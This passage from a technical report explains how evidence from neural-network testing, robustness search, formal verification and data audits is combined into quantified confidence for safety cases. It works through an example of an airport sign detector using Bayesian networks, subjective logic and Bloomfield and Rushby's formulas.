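Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, found several problems with this variance-based coverage score. Suppose two tests make a neuron output 10 and −10, which gives a variance of 100. Adding two tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, so the score falls even though more testing has been done. Yuan and colleagues avoid this by updating the score only when it rises, but then the order of the tests matters. Starting with 5 and −5 gives a final score of 62.5, while starting with 10 and −10 gives 100. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, changing the order lowered coverage by up to 10.42%. The score also has no maximum, so developers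 can't use it to decide when to stop testing, and one layer can account for nearly all of it.

Experiments on whether coverage helps to find faults have mostly been discouraging. To count a network's faults, *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) first grouped misclassified images with similar features and treated each group as one fault. To check the grouping, the researchers retrained a network on 85% of the images in a group. On average, the network then correctly classified 67% of the group's remaining images, compared with 28% of the images in other groups. The groups were therefore a reasonable but imperfect approximation of separate faults.

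The experimenters then drew 60 random test sets of each size and calculated the rank correlation between a set's score and the number of faults it exposed. A correlation of 1 means that sets with higher scores always exposed more faults, and 0 means there was no such tendency. They also tried geometric diversity, which measures how much the images in a set differ from one another and doesn't use the tested network's neurons.

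| Images in each test set | Neuron coverage, CIFAR-10 | Neuron coverage, MNIST | Geometric diversity, CIFAR-10 | Geometric diversity, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.22 | −0.07 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| 200 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| 300 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 400 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.35 |

For neuron coverage, only the two largest correlations on MNIST were statistically significant. Even a correlation of 0.29 accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in ranks. Dividing each neuron's range into sections produced no significant correlation at any size. Geometric diversity correlated more consistently with faults, but still weakly.

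The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) also reports no significant correlation between coverage based on neuron outputs and the rate at which networks misclassify natural inputs. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reaches the conclusion stated in its title. *D-Score* (2023) cites evaluations in which raising neuron coverage reduced the number of defects detected and made test inputs less natural.

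*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) repeated an earlier comparison between searches guided by coverage and searches guided by gradients, which show how small changes to an input affect the network's output. Coverage was again the less effective guide, but retraining a network on the examples from gradient searches did not repair the defects that coverage-guided searches had found. The two methods therefore find partly different defects, so a coverage-guided search can be worth running even if its coverage score means little.

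Kim and colleagues argue that researchers shouldn't expect coverage to measure how well a test set finds faults. A test set of only difficult edge cases may expose many faults while leaving ordinary cases untested, so its coverage should be low. They criticise Yuan and colleagues for assuming that a set of deliberately misleading images should score higher than an ordinary test set.

The argument is sound, but it gives developers no reason to trust a network more when its tests had high neuron coverage. If high-coverage tests are no more likely than other tests of the same size to expose a bad network, passing them is no more convincing. Measures of input variety look more promising. Kim and colleagues point to one that counts combinations of image features and correlates strongly with fault detection.

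### Robustness tests

In a robustness test, testers take an input that the network handles correctly, such as an image, and set a limit on how far they may change it, such as 2 parts in 255 for the brightness of each pixel. They then search within that limit for a changed image that makes the network give a wrong answer. Such an image is called a counterexample, or an adversarial example if someone designed it to mislead the network. A common search method, projected gradient descent, repeatedly changes the image in the direction that most increases the network's error, while staying within the limit.

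A counterexample proves that the network is not robust to changes of the tested size around the tested image. If a search finds none, one may still exist, so how much confidence the search should add depends on how often the method misses counterexamples.

In the 2026 verification competition, a deliberately basic tool called SuperSimple searched for counterexamples with projected gradient descent. More advanced tools searched the same cases and in some benchmarks found many counterexamples that SuperSimple had missed. Every search fails if no counterexample exists, so the likelihood ratio of a failed search is 1 divided by the share of real counterexamples that the method misses. The second column of the table gives the largest number of cases in which any single tool found a counterexample.

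| Benchmark | Cases with a counterexample | Found by the basic search | Likelihood ratio of a failed search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification (safeNLP) | 662 | 662 | Too high to estimate |
| Digits and small photographs (CORA) | 127 | 126 | About 127 |
| Photographs (TinyImageNet) | 39 | 35 | About 10 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 47 | 38 | About 5 |
| Hidden counterexamples (SoundnessBench) | 45 | 0 | 1 |

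The same search method therefore gives strong evidence for one kind of network and no useful evidence for another. SoundnessBench is an extreme case because it was built to hide counterexamples from gradient searches. But a developer testing a new network doesn't know in advance which row it resembles. The ratios for CORA and TinyImageNet may also be too high, because some cases remain unsolved and could contain counterexamples that every tool missed.

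These ratios apply to the claim that no counterexample exists close to a particular input. A claim about failures in use also depends on whether the tested changes resemble real ones. A network might be robust to every small change in pixel brightness and still miss a sign obscured by wet snow. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) distinguishes natural disturbances, such as sensor noise and bad weather, from deliberate manipulation.

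Conversely, a counterexample may rarely occur in practice. In the competition's traffic sign benchmark, the winning tool found counterexamples in 36 of 45 cases, although the three networks classified between 82% and 96% of ordinary German signs correctly. Weighting local errors, as Dong and colleagues do, is one way to allow for this.

Training a network to do well on robustness tests can also make it worse at its ordinary task. Ladner and colleagues give results for networks of the same design trained to resist different amounts of change. A network trained to withstand changes of 2 parts in 255 classified 83.54% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly, while one trained to withstand 8 parts in 255 classified only 57.19% correctly. The second network made more than twice as many errors on unaltered images, so its overall failure rate would almost certainly be higher in an application where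 large disturbances are rare.

### What a verifier proves

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to settle whether a counterexample exists anywhere in a specified set of inputs. Its user supplies the network, the set and the condition that the output should meet. For an image x₀ and a limit ε, the usual claim is:

for every image x whose pixels each differ from those of x₀ by at most ε, the network gives the correct class

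There are too many such images to test one by one, so verifiers calculate bounds on the network's possible outputs. For example, a tiny network might have one input x between 0.5 and 1.5. One neuron outputs a, which is x, or zero if x is negative. Another outputs b, which is x − 1, or zero if that is negative. The network's score is a − b, and the user wants proof that it always exceeds 0.2.

Over the whole range, a lies between 0.5 and 1.5, and b between 0 and 0.5. The lowest score these bounds allow is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so the calculation doesn't yet prove the claim. This bound is too low because a and b can't reach those two values for the same x. The verifier can therefore split the range at 1. When x is between 0.5 and 1, b is always 0, so the score is at least 0.5. When x is between 1 and 1.5, a is at least 1 and b is at most 0.5, so the score is again at least 0.5. The claim is therefore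 true for every x in the range, including values nobody tested.

Large networks may need a huge number of splits, and verifiers often run out of time. Thirteen tools took part in the 2026 competition. Its main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 cases, up from 16 benchmarks a year earlier (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The smallest networks had about 100 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and the largest had 138 million.

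The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 cases, or 94%. It proved the claim in 1,982 of them and found a counterexample in 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108. Its two developers built it in two months with an AI coding tool, mostly using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The table shows some of the winner's results.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Cases | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
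|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small camera movements | 0.5 to 7.4 million | 100 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| ImageNet photographs | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

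The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The winner proved every claim about the largest network but solved only 62% of the cases for vision transformers, which are almost 2,000 times smaller. Time limits explain part of the difference, since tools had 100 seconds per transformer case and an average of 20 minutes per case for the large network. Transformers also contain operations that are harder to bound tightly. The claims differed too, and some about the large network allowed only a single pixel to change.

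The traffic sign benchmark is the closest to the airport sign detector, and no tool proved any of the benchmark's claims. Its networks have heavily simplified weights, so other sign detectors might be easier to verify.

### When the scene changes

A proof applies only to the specified set of inputs, and for camera images this set is usually tiny compared with the changes that happen in use. For example, the benchmark for camera movements makes claims about real motion instead of arbitrary pixel changes, and α,β-CROWN proved 93 of its 100 claims. But the movements were only around a hundredth of a millimetre, or 0.00025 degrees. An aircraft taxiing at 30 knots travels about 1.5 metres between images taken a tenth of a second apart, roughly 150,000 times further than the movements covered by the proofs.

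Making the set of images larger doesn't necessarily help. Sunset, rain or a shadow changes many pixels by large amounts in a coordinated way. A set that allowed every pixel to change that much independently would include images in which the sign had vanished, so no detector could meet the condition.

Some researchers describe changes to the scene with a second network that generates images. In one competition benchmark, a generator turns an aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers representing the surroundings into a picture of a taxiway, and a controller uses the picture to steer. The verifier treats the two networks as one. The winning tool proved 59 of 60 claims that the steering output stays close to a simple formula over a range of positions and surroundings, and found a counterexample to the other. These results are much closer to a claim about real driving on a taxiway, but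 they also assume that the generator's pictures match what the camera would see, so they don't cover a wet taxiway if the generator can't produce one.

Proofs are more informative when a component has only a few inputs with clear physical meanings. The collision-avoidance networks receive five numbers that describe the positions and motion of aircraft. Engineers can specify ranges of these numbers that correspond to whole classes of encounter, and a proof then covers every encounter in those ranges. Another benchmark has controllers with two to six inputs and requires proofs over all the states in which they are meant to work. For such components, a proof can replace a lot of testing, as long as the sensors are accurate.

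A verifier can also be wrong. The organisers recorded 1 incorrect or unsupported result for α,β-CROWN, 94 for the fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, and 955 for Agate, an early version of a new tool. Some of these were invalid counterexamples rather than false proofs, and Agate's developer blamed its total partly on a late bug in how the tool reported counterexamples. The organisers can expose a false proof when another tool finds a valid counterexample, but they usually have no independent record of the right answer.

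In the vision transformer benchmark, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 cases, while the overall winner reported 123. The benchmark's designers had removed the cases for which they could find counterexamples, and they warn that it may therefore fail to expose unsound tools. ACT had 10 incorrect results elsewhere, so its score of 200 is weak evidence that all its claims are true. Even a correct proof may not hold for the network as it runs, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic and the network uses rounded numbers. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

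A well-checked proof is very strong evidence for the claim it proves, with a very high likelihood ratio. But it may provide almost no evidence that a detector misses fewer than 2 signs in 10,000 flights, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. For example, a detector can be provably robust around every clear image in the test set and still fail in fog.

### Which errors remain

Burton proposes a causal model that connects these kinds of evidence to failures. A cause, such as too little training data or a change in the surroundings, leaves the network with a weakness. Certain inputs trigger the weakness and produce an error, which becomes a safety-related failure if later processing doesn't catch it. Engineers use data checks to look for causes, and robustness tests, proofs and coverage scores to look for weaknesses in the network. In operational testing, they count the resulting failures.

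Burton divides the evidence for a safety case into four categories:

| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Measured failure rate | Tests on representative inputs |
| Weaknesses of the network | Distribution of errors, robustness, response to difficult conditions |
| Protection during operation | Plausibility checks, comparison with another sensor, detection of unfamiliar inputs |
| Improvements during development | Better training data, a different network design, narrower operating conditions |

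Developers analyse each type of error separately. For pedestrian detection, Burton traces some missed pedestrians to a lack of robustness, which developers can reduce by training on adversarial examples. Burton traces others to gaps in the training data and suggests comparing the system's detections with data from other sensors. For false detections caused by misleading patterns in the training data, the system can check whether the supposed pedestrian moves plausibly. Each measure needs its own metric and target.

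Invented figures for the sign detector show why this is useful. Suppose it makes 10 errors in 10,000 flights because of fog, and a second sensor catches 95% of them. It makes another 5 because of glare, and the sensor catches half. The failures that remain are

10 × 0.05 + 5 × 0.5 = 3 in 10,000 flights

The target is fewer than 2. Eliminating every fog error would leave 2.5, while halving the glare errors would leave 1.75. Adding glare images would therefore help more than adding fog images, even though fog causes twice as many errors in the network. Proofs about small pixel changes would contribute nothing unless those changes were related to glare.

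The model does not supply such figures. Burton says that inferring an acceptable failure rate from the individual results requires a "leap of faith", and wants developers to make it as small as possible. They would have to show that each measured property is related to the remaining failures. Burton also asks researchers to show that a proposed method reduces the overall rate of safety-related failures, in addition to measuring some property of the network. The experiments on neuron coverage tested part of such a link between a measured property and failures, and found it weak.

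The studies of data, coverage, robustness and proof described above all used benchmark data or simulated tasks, and none followed a component into service. The table compares what each activity contributes.

| Activity | Claim that a good result supports | Main blind spot | Has one of these studies measured a link to failures in use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check that data are representative | The data cover the listed conditions | Conditions nobody listed, and failures to learn from good data | No, but errors rose about fivefold when a network trained on German signs met Chinese ones |
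| Check that test data are separate | The test score reflects performance on new data | Real conditions missing from both sets | No |
| Label audit | The test score counts errors correctly | Mistakes that the labels and the network share | No, but Northcutt and colleagues measured effects on the choice of model |
| Neuron coverage | The tests activated most of the network | Wrong answers that involve neurons already counted as covered | No, and correlations with faults in benchmark images are weak or absent |
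| Robustness test | A search found no counterexample near the tested inputs | Counterexamples that the search misses, and larger or different changes | No, but competition results show how often a basic search misses counterexamples |
| Proof | No counterexample exists in the specified set | Every input outside the set, and errors in the verifier | No |

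## How evidence from several activities is combined into one level of confidence

A safety case for a sign detector may include flight tests, data audits, robustness tests and proofs. To combine them, an assessor has to know how much they overlap. Suppose one test has raised confidence in the claim to 0.75, or odds of 3 to 1, and the detector then passes a second test with a likelihood ratio of 3. If the two tests' errors are independent, the odds rise to 9 to 1 and confidence to 0.9. If the second test uses the same images and scoring as the first, its result was already certain, and confidence stays at 0.75.

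Many pairs of tests fall between these extremes. Bayes' rule still applies, but the assessor needs a likelihood ratio for detectors that have already passed the first test:

P(second pass, given a first pass and a true claim) / P(second pass, given a first pass and a false claim)

In this example, a detector passes each test with probability 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false. The table is based on the assumption that the second test repeats the first result with some probability and is otherwise independent of it.

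| Chance that the second test repeats the first | Likelihood ratio of the second pass | Confidence after both passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 0.90 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.81 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.75 |

With an even chance of repetition, the second pass adds 0.06 to confidence, less than half of what an independent test would add.

### How different methods share a blind spot

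Dependence between tests is harder to notice when their methods look different. Suppose one test replays recorded flights, and the other adds rain and glare to photographs from different airports. The tests share no images, but the same team labelled both sets and overlooked faded signs. Neither test would count a missed faded sign as an error, because both check only the signs that the team labelled.

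Two activities can also share a simulator, a list of operating conditions or a misunderstanding of what pilots need. In *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026) observe that several metrics often rely on the same dataset or model, which violates the independence that many calculations assume.

Even separate assumptions may be wrong for related reasons. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) gives the example of engineers who discover that their tests did not represent real use. They might then also doubt whether they had written the right specification, because the discovery suggests that they do not understand the system well. Using more people does not necessarily solve this. The paper cites a study which found that physicists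 around the world were overconfident for more than a century about how accurately they had measured constants such as the speed of light.

### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network makes such shared causes explicit. It is a diagram in which each node is an uncertain fact and each arrow shows that one fact directly affects another. Each node has a table of probabilities, and software applies Bayes' rule to the whole diagram.

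For the two tests of the sign detector, the network needs a node for the labels, with arrows to both test results. Suppose the assessor thinks there is a 20% chance that the labels omit faded signs. If they do, a detector that ignores faded signs passes both tests. If the labels are complete, such a detector passes each test independently with probability 0.125. A good detector passes each test with probability 0.9 whether or not the labels omit faded signs, because the tests count only missed signs.

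Taken alone, each test is the same as before, since a bad detector passes it with probability 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3. But the chance that a bad detector passes both is

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.125² = 0.2125

A good detector passes both with probability 0.9² = 0.81. The two passes together therefore have a likelihood ratio of 3.8, not 9, and they raise confidence from 0.5 to 0.79. They also raise the chance that the labels are incomplete from 20% to 35%, because incomplete labels are one explanation for the passes. An audit would then raise confidence to 0.98 if it found the labels complete, or lower it to 0.45 if it found that faded signs were missing.

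In their December 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby give a slightly larger network for a conventional program. The specification affects both the program and the test oracle, so one mistake in it can make the program faulty and also prevent the oracle from detecting the fault. Using invented probabilities, they calculate that tests would pass a correct program 99% of the time and a faulty one 33% of the time, a likelihood ratio of only 3. If developers first make sure the specification is testable, the 33% falls to 13% and the ratio rises to about 7.5.

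These results correspond to an 86% chance that a faulty oracle passes a faulty program, but the report's table gives 30%. With 30%, the figures for a faulty program would be 14% and 8%. The advice to check the specification still holds, but the discrepancy shows how easily a wrong entry can go unnoticed, even in a model with only five nodes.

Someone who knows the project has to draw the network. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that software can't derive it from a safety case, because the case does not record which claims depend on one another. They therefore recommend networks only for the parts of an argument with complicated dependencies.

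### Arguments with two lines of evidence

Engineers sometimes support one claim with two separate arguments, often called legs, in the hope that one will hold if the other fails. The safety case for the Sizewell B nuclear power plant in Britain used two legs to support the claimed failure probability of its protection software. In similar cases, one leg may use tests and the other a mathematical proof, or two teams may analyse the same evidence without communicating.

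Bloomfield and Littlewood separate two kinds of doubt within a leg. Let p be the probability that its assumptions are false, and α the doubt that remains even if they are true, for example because the test was short. If the assessor cautiously treats the claim as false whenever the assumptions are false, then

doubt from one leg ≤ α(1 − p) + p

When α and p are both 0.1, the doubt is 0.19 and confidence is 81%. More testing of the same kind reduces α but not p, so confidence cannot exceed 90%.

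Now add a second test leg with the same α and p but different assumptions, and let r be the probability that both sets of assumptions are false. The bound becomes

doubt from two legs ≤ α(1 − r) + r

A proof can add more confidence than another test, because it leaves no doubt if it covers the whole claim and its assumptions are true. The doubt that remains after combining a test leg with a proof leg is at most r plus α times the probability that only the proof's assumptions are false. The table applies both formulas when each set of assumptions has a 10% chance of being false.

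| Chance that both sets of assumptions are false | Two test legs | A test leg and a proof leg |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (they always fail together) | 81% | 90% |
| 5% | 85.5% | 94.5% |
| 1% (they fail independently) | 89.1% | 98.1% |
| 0% (they never fail together) | 90% | 99% |

The proof alone gives 90% confidence. If the two sets of assumptions always fail together, the second leg adds no confidence to the stronger one.

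The right-hand column applies to few learned components, because a proof about small changes in pixel brightness doesn't show that a detector rarely misses signs. The column is better suited to controllers with a few physical inputs.

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, used a Bayesian network to study an argument with two legs, testing and verification, for the claim that a system fails less than once in 1,000 demands. A wrong oracle could undermine the tests and a wrong specification could undermine the verification, and the assessor believed that these two errors tended to occur together. In one example, each leg alone left a doubt of 0.12, and both together left 0.045. Multiplying the two doubts, as if the legs were independent, would have given 0.014, about a third of the correct figure.

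They also found that favourable evidence can reduce confidence. In another example, an assessor starts with 80% confidence in the claim. A successful verification alone would raise it to 96.6%, and 10,006 failure-free tests alone would raise it to 99.96%. With both results, confidence is only 96.7%, so adding the verification to the tests increases the doubt almost ninetyfold.

The assessor's initial beliefs explain this result. The assessor thinks that perfect software is very unlikely, and that imperfect software would almost never pass verification against a correct specification, while any system would pass against a wrong one. A successful verification is therefore a sign that the specification may be wrong. The probability that it is wrong is 0.04% after the tests alone and 3.7% after both results. Because a wrong specification nearly always comes with a wrong oracle in this example,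 the assessor stops trusting the tests too.

Littlewood and Wright found these beliefs by numerical search and leave open whether any real expert would hold similar ones. A milder form of the same effect occurs with the sign detector's network, where two passes make the assessor more suspicious of the labels. A developer can remove much of that suspicion by checking the shared assumption directly, as the label audit does.

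### Ignorance and disbelief as separate quantities

In ordinary probability, a confidence of 0.5 can mean that an assessor has no evidence or has a lot of evidence that is evenly balanced. Dempster–Shafer theory and subjective logic distinguish these cases by dividing the assessor's belief into three parts that add up to 1: belief that the claim is true, belief that it is false, and uncommitted belief.

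In Dempster–Shafer theory, an assessor with no evidence leaves all belief uncommitted. The plausibility of a claim is 1 minus the belief that it is false, so belief and plausibility are the lower and upper limits on confidence in the claim. Suppose the assessor decides that one passed test justifies a belief of 2/3 in the claim about the detector, no disbelief, and 1/3 uncommitted. The claim then has a plausibility of 1 and its negation has a plausibility of 1/3, so the ratio between them equals the test's likelihood ratio of 3.

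Dempster's rule combines two independent sources by multiplying their parts. After two passes, the uncommitted part is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, and belief in the claim is the remaining 8/9. The plausibilities of the claim and its negation are now in the ratio 9 to 1, as in the Bayesian calculation.

If the detector passes one test and fails the other, the sources conflict. A failure has a likelihood ratio of one seventh, so let it justify a disbelief of 6/7 and leave 1/7 uncommitted. The products are:

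| | Second test: false (6/7) | Second test: uncommitted (1/7) |
|---|---|---|
| First test: true (2/3) | 12/21, contradictory | 2/21, true |
| First test: uncommitted (1/3) | 6/21, false | 1/21, uncommitted |

The rule discards the contradictory 12/21, more than half of the total, and rescales the rest to give a belief of 2/9, a disbelief of 6/9 and 1/9 uncommitted. Bloomfield and Rushby note that researchers have questioned the rule and proposed many alternatives, and that different methods for safety cases use different rules.

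Subjective logic calculates the three parts from amounts of evidence. With r units of evidence for a claim and s units against it, Herd and colleagues use

belief = r / (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

An assessor turns belief and uncertainty into a single probability by adding a share of the uncertainty, usually half, to the belief. One pass of the sign test can count as 2 units of evidence in favour, which makes belief and uncertainty both 0.5 and the probability 0.75. A failure can count as 6 units against, which makes the probability 0.125. Bayes' rule gives the same two probabilities.

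Cumulative fusion adds up the units of independent evidence. When evidence is dependent, averaging fusion averages the units instead, so a second test that repeats the first changes nothing. The table compares the methods, listing belief, disbelief and uncommitted belief or uncertainty in that order.

| Evidence | Bayes' rule | Dempster–Shafer theory | Subjective logic | Probability from subjective logic |
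|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.50 |
| One pass | 0.75 | 0.67, 0, 0.33 | 0.50, 0, 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Two independent passes | 0.90 | 0.89, 0, 0.11 | 0.67, 0, 0.33 | 0.83 |
| A pass and a repeat of it | 0.75 | Dempster's rule does not apply | 0.50, 0, 0.50 | 0.75 |
| A pass and a failure | 0.30 | 0.22, 0.67, 0.11 | 0.20, 0.60, 0.20 | 0.30 |

Passing two independent tests gives 0.83 in subjective logic and 0.90 under Bayes' rule, because subjective logic adds units of evidence and Bayes' rule multiplies odds. Neither method can show whether two tests are independent, so the assessor still has to decide that before choosing a rule. Averaging covers only the extreme case of dependence, in which the second test adds nothing. Herd and colleagues leave a systematic treatment of shared datasets and models to future work.

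Subjective logic can be extended from single claims to whole arguments. For each link, an assessor states how strongly the conclusion would hold if the premise were true, and how strongly if it were false. In one worked example, a true premise gives a belief of 0.95 in the conclusion and leaves 0.05 uncertain. Even with complete belief in all three pieces of evidence, belief in the top claim was only 0.86, and the rest was uncertainty from the links. With more realistic evidence, the top claim had a belief of 0.74, a disbelief of 0.05 and an uncertainty of 0.21. Large uncertainty is a reason to collect more evidence, whereas large disbelief suggests that the system needs changing.

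*A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015) defines confidence with belief theory and uses Bayesian networks to propagate it from lower-level claims to the claims they support. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) applies subjective logic to safety arguments that engineers update while the system is running.

### Bloomfield and Rushby's formulas

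Bloomfield and Rushby express confidence as a single ordinary probability, which does not separate ignorance from disbelief. In their method, assessors search for objections and check that the conclusion follows from the claims below it before calculating confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby consider Dempster–Shafer theory a poor fit for the calculation because it mixes whether an argument is sound with how strong it is.

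Their earlier method had two formulas for a claim that rests on several subclaims. One multiplies the confidences:

confidence in the claim ≥ c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ

The other adds the doubts, where each doubt is 1 minus the confidence:

doubt in the claim ≤ d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ

The sum of doubts is safe however the subclaims depend on each other. But both the confidence it gives and the product of the subclaims' confidences fall with every claim added to the case. With 20 subclaims at 95% confidence each, the product is 36% and the sum of doubts leaves no confidence at all. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either formula for general use, because the top claim always gets very low confidence and the structure of the argument hardly affects the result. Adding a second, independent test of the same claim would lower the calculated confidence, even though the extra evidence should raise it.

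Barrett and colleagues ran into this problem when they applied the earlier method to an advanced AI model. They warned that small doubts add up in arguments of ordinary size, and suggested that supporting the same claim with several diverse subarguments might work better.

Applying the 2025 method means examining how the subclaims remove concerns about the claim above them. A concern is a possible situation in which that claim would be false. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish four cases.

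**Diverse subclaims** address the same concerns by different means. For example, developers might use both tests and static analysis to show that a program has no unreachable code. If the methods are independent, a concern remains only when both fail to remove it:

doubt in the claim = d₁ × d₂ × … × dₙ

If tests give 95% confidence, static analysis gives 90%, and the two are independent, the combined doubt is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, so the combined confidence is 99.5%. Independence matters more when each method is weak. Two methods that each give 49% confidence would give 74% together if independent, but without that assumption the true figure could be anywhere from 49% to 98%.

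Assessors also need confidence that the step of reasoning is valid, for instance that the methods are independent. Bloomfield and Rushby call this condition a sideclaim and multiply the combined confidence by the confidence in the sideclaim. If confidence in the sideclaim is 90%, the combined 99.5% drops to about 89.5%, which is below the 95% from tests alone. That is too low if only independence is in doubt, because the test results would still stand. An assessor who fell back on the 95% whenever the methods were not independent would get 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%.

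The formula also counts the starting belief more than once. In the sign example, each test alone raises confidence from 0.5 to 0.75. Multiplying the doubts gives 0.94 for both tests, which is higher than the 0.90 given by Bayes' rule because each 0.75 already includes the initial 0.5. Two useless tests that each left confidence at 0.5 would appear to raise it to 0.75. Bloomfield and Rushby have assessors check the strength of evidence first, which should exclude useless tests, but weak ones would still count for too much.

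**Partitioned subclaims** each address a different part of the concerns, such as different hazards or operating conditions. The assessor weights each confidence by the share of concerns in its part:

confidence in the claim = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ

Bloomfield and Rushby give an example in which 60% of the risk comes from one hazard alone, 30% from a second alone, and 10% from everything else, including both hazards at once. If confidence in the subclaims for these three parts is 90%, 95% and 80%, the average weighted by risk is 90.5%. Including 99% confidence in a sideclaim that the list is complete reduces this to 89.6%. The average is suitable if the concerns are mutually exclusive. If a system could have weaknesses in all three parts and the claim required every part to be safe, the probability that all three subclaims were true would be only 68%, assuming they were independent.

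**Contained subclaims** overlap completely, so that one removes every concern the others remove. The result is the largest single confidence:

confidence in the claim ≥ the largest of c₁, c₂, …, cₙ

If static analysis could find only problems the tests would also find, confidence would stay at 95%. This is also a safe lower limit for diverse subclaims when nobody can show that they are independent.

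**Cumulative subclaims** depend on one another in sequence, so the assessor multiplies conditional probabilities:

confidence in the claim = c₁ × P(second, given the first) × P(third, given the first two)

In Barrett and colleagues' example, the claim is that a dangerous AI function would be out of service within a week. This requires monitoring to detect a new kind of attack, staff to revise the safety case, and the operator to take the system offline. Confidences of 48%, 81% and 56% in these steps give a combined confidence of 21.8%. The earlier product formula gave the same figure, and the low value is correct here because the plan fails if any step fails.

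Bloomfield and Rushby compare the formulas on three subclaims with confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8. The weighted average uses weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the cumulative case uses conditional probabilities of 0.89 and 0.95 for the second and third steps.

| Relation between the subclaims | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| Unknown, but all must be true (sum of doubts) | 0.55 |
| Independent, and all must be true (product) | 0.612 |
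| Cumulative | 0.761 |
| Partitioned, equal weights | 0.85 |
| Partitioned, weighted | 0.865 |
| Contained | 0.9 |
| Diverse and independent | 0.997 |

With the same three starting confidences, the doubt ranges from 0.45 to 0.003, a factor of 150. How the subclaims relate can therefore matter far more than small improvements in any one of them. Bloomfield and Rushby advise assessors who are unsure about dependence to try several formulas and investigate further if the results differ significantly.

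### What one activity adds

An assessor can find how much confidence an activity adds by removing its result and recalculating. In the unreachable code example, removing the static analysis lowers confidence from 99.5% to 95%, so it adds 4.5 percentage points. Removing the tests instead lowers confidence from 99.5% to 90%, so they add 9.5 points. But if the tests would find everything that the static analysis finds, removing the static analysis doesn't change the confidence.

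The network for the sign detector shows more clearly how the confidence gained from one activity depends on the rest of the case. The table gives the gain from an audit that finds the labels complete.

| Other evidence | Confidence without the audit | Confidence with the audit | Gain from the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| One passed test | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| Two passed tests | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.19 |

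The audit alone adds no confidence in the detector, because complete labels are not evidence of how well the detector works. It helps by making the tests trustworthy. The confidence added by the second test also depends on what other evidence there is. It adds 0.25 as the only evidence, 0.04 after the first test, and 0.10 after the first test and the audit.

The gains from the separate activities therefore don't add up to the gain from all three. Removing the audit from the full case lowers confidence by 0.19, and removing either test lowers it by 0.10. These drops total about 0.40, but the three activities together raised confidence by 0.48. Assessors can share the 0.48 among the activities by averaging each one's gain over all six orders in which the results could arrive, which gives about 0.19 for each test and 0.11 for the audit. This average is reasonable for assigning credit afterwards,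 but it is a poor guide to what to do next. A developer with two passed tests and no audit needs to know that the audit could raise confidence from 0.79 to 0.98 if the labels are complete, and would lower it to 0.45 if they aren't.

Comparisons like this don't need numbers as accurate as a pass threshold does. According to Nešić (2021), the idea behind many calculations of belief is to treat a claim as true once its calculated belief exceeds a preset threshold. Bloomfield and Rushby mainly recommend calculations for comparing arguments and finding weak points. Barrett and colleagues report that Bloomfield and Rushby give little weight to the absolute values calculated for claims high in an argument.

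### Doubts that are hard to express as numbers

All these calculations need probabilities for each piece of evidence and for the links between them. In *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, Burton and Herd examine where those probabilities are available, using a four-level scale of uncertainty. The table illustrates the scale with the sign detector.

| Level | Source of uncertainty | Example |
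|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chance in the world | Whether glare hides the next sign |
| 2 | Limited statistical evidence | Too few test flights |
| 3 | Evidence that may be incomplete or irrelevant | Test flights without fog |
| 4 | Too little knowledge of how the system and its surroundings behave | Nobody knows which conditions make the detector fail |

Statistical methods work at the first two levels. At the third, an assessor may be able to use subjective probabilities or a theory of evidence such as Dempster–Shafer. At the fourth, Burton and Herd think that reliable numbers are no longer possible and that assessors have to rely largely on qualitative judgement. Collecting data from more flights reduces uncertainty only at the second level, so serious doubt can remain at the fourth even when the statistical range is very narrow.

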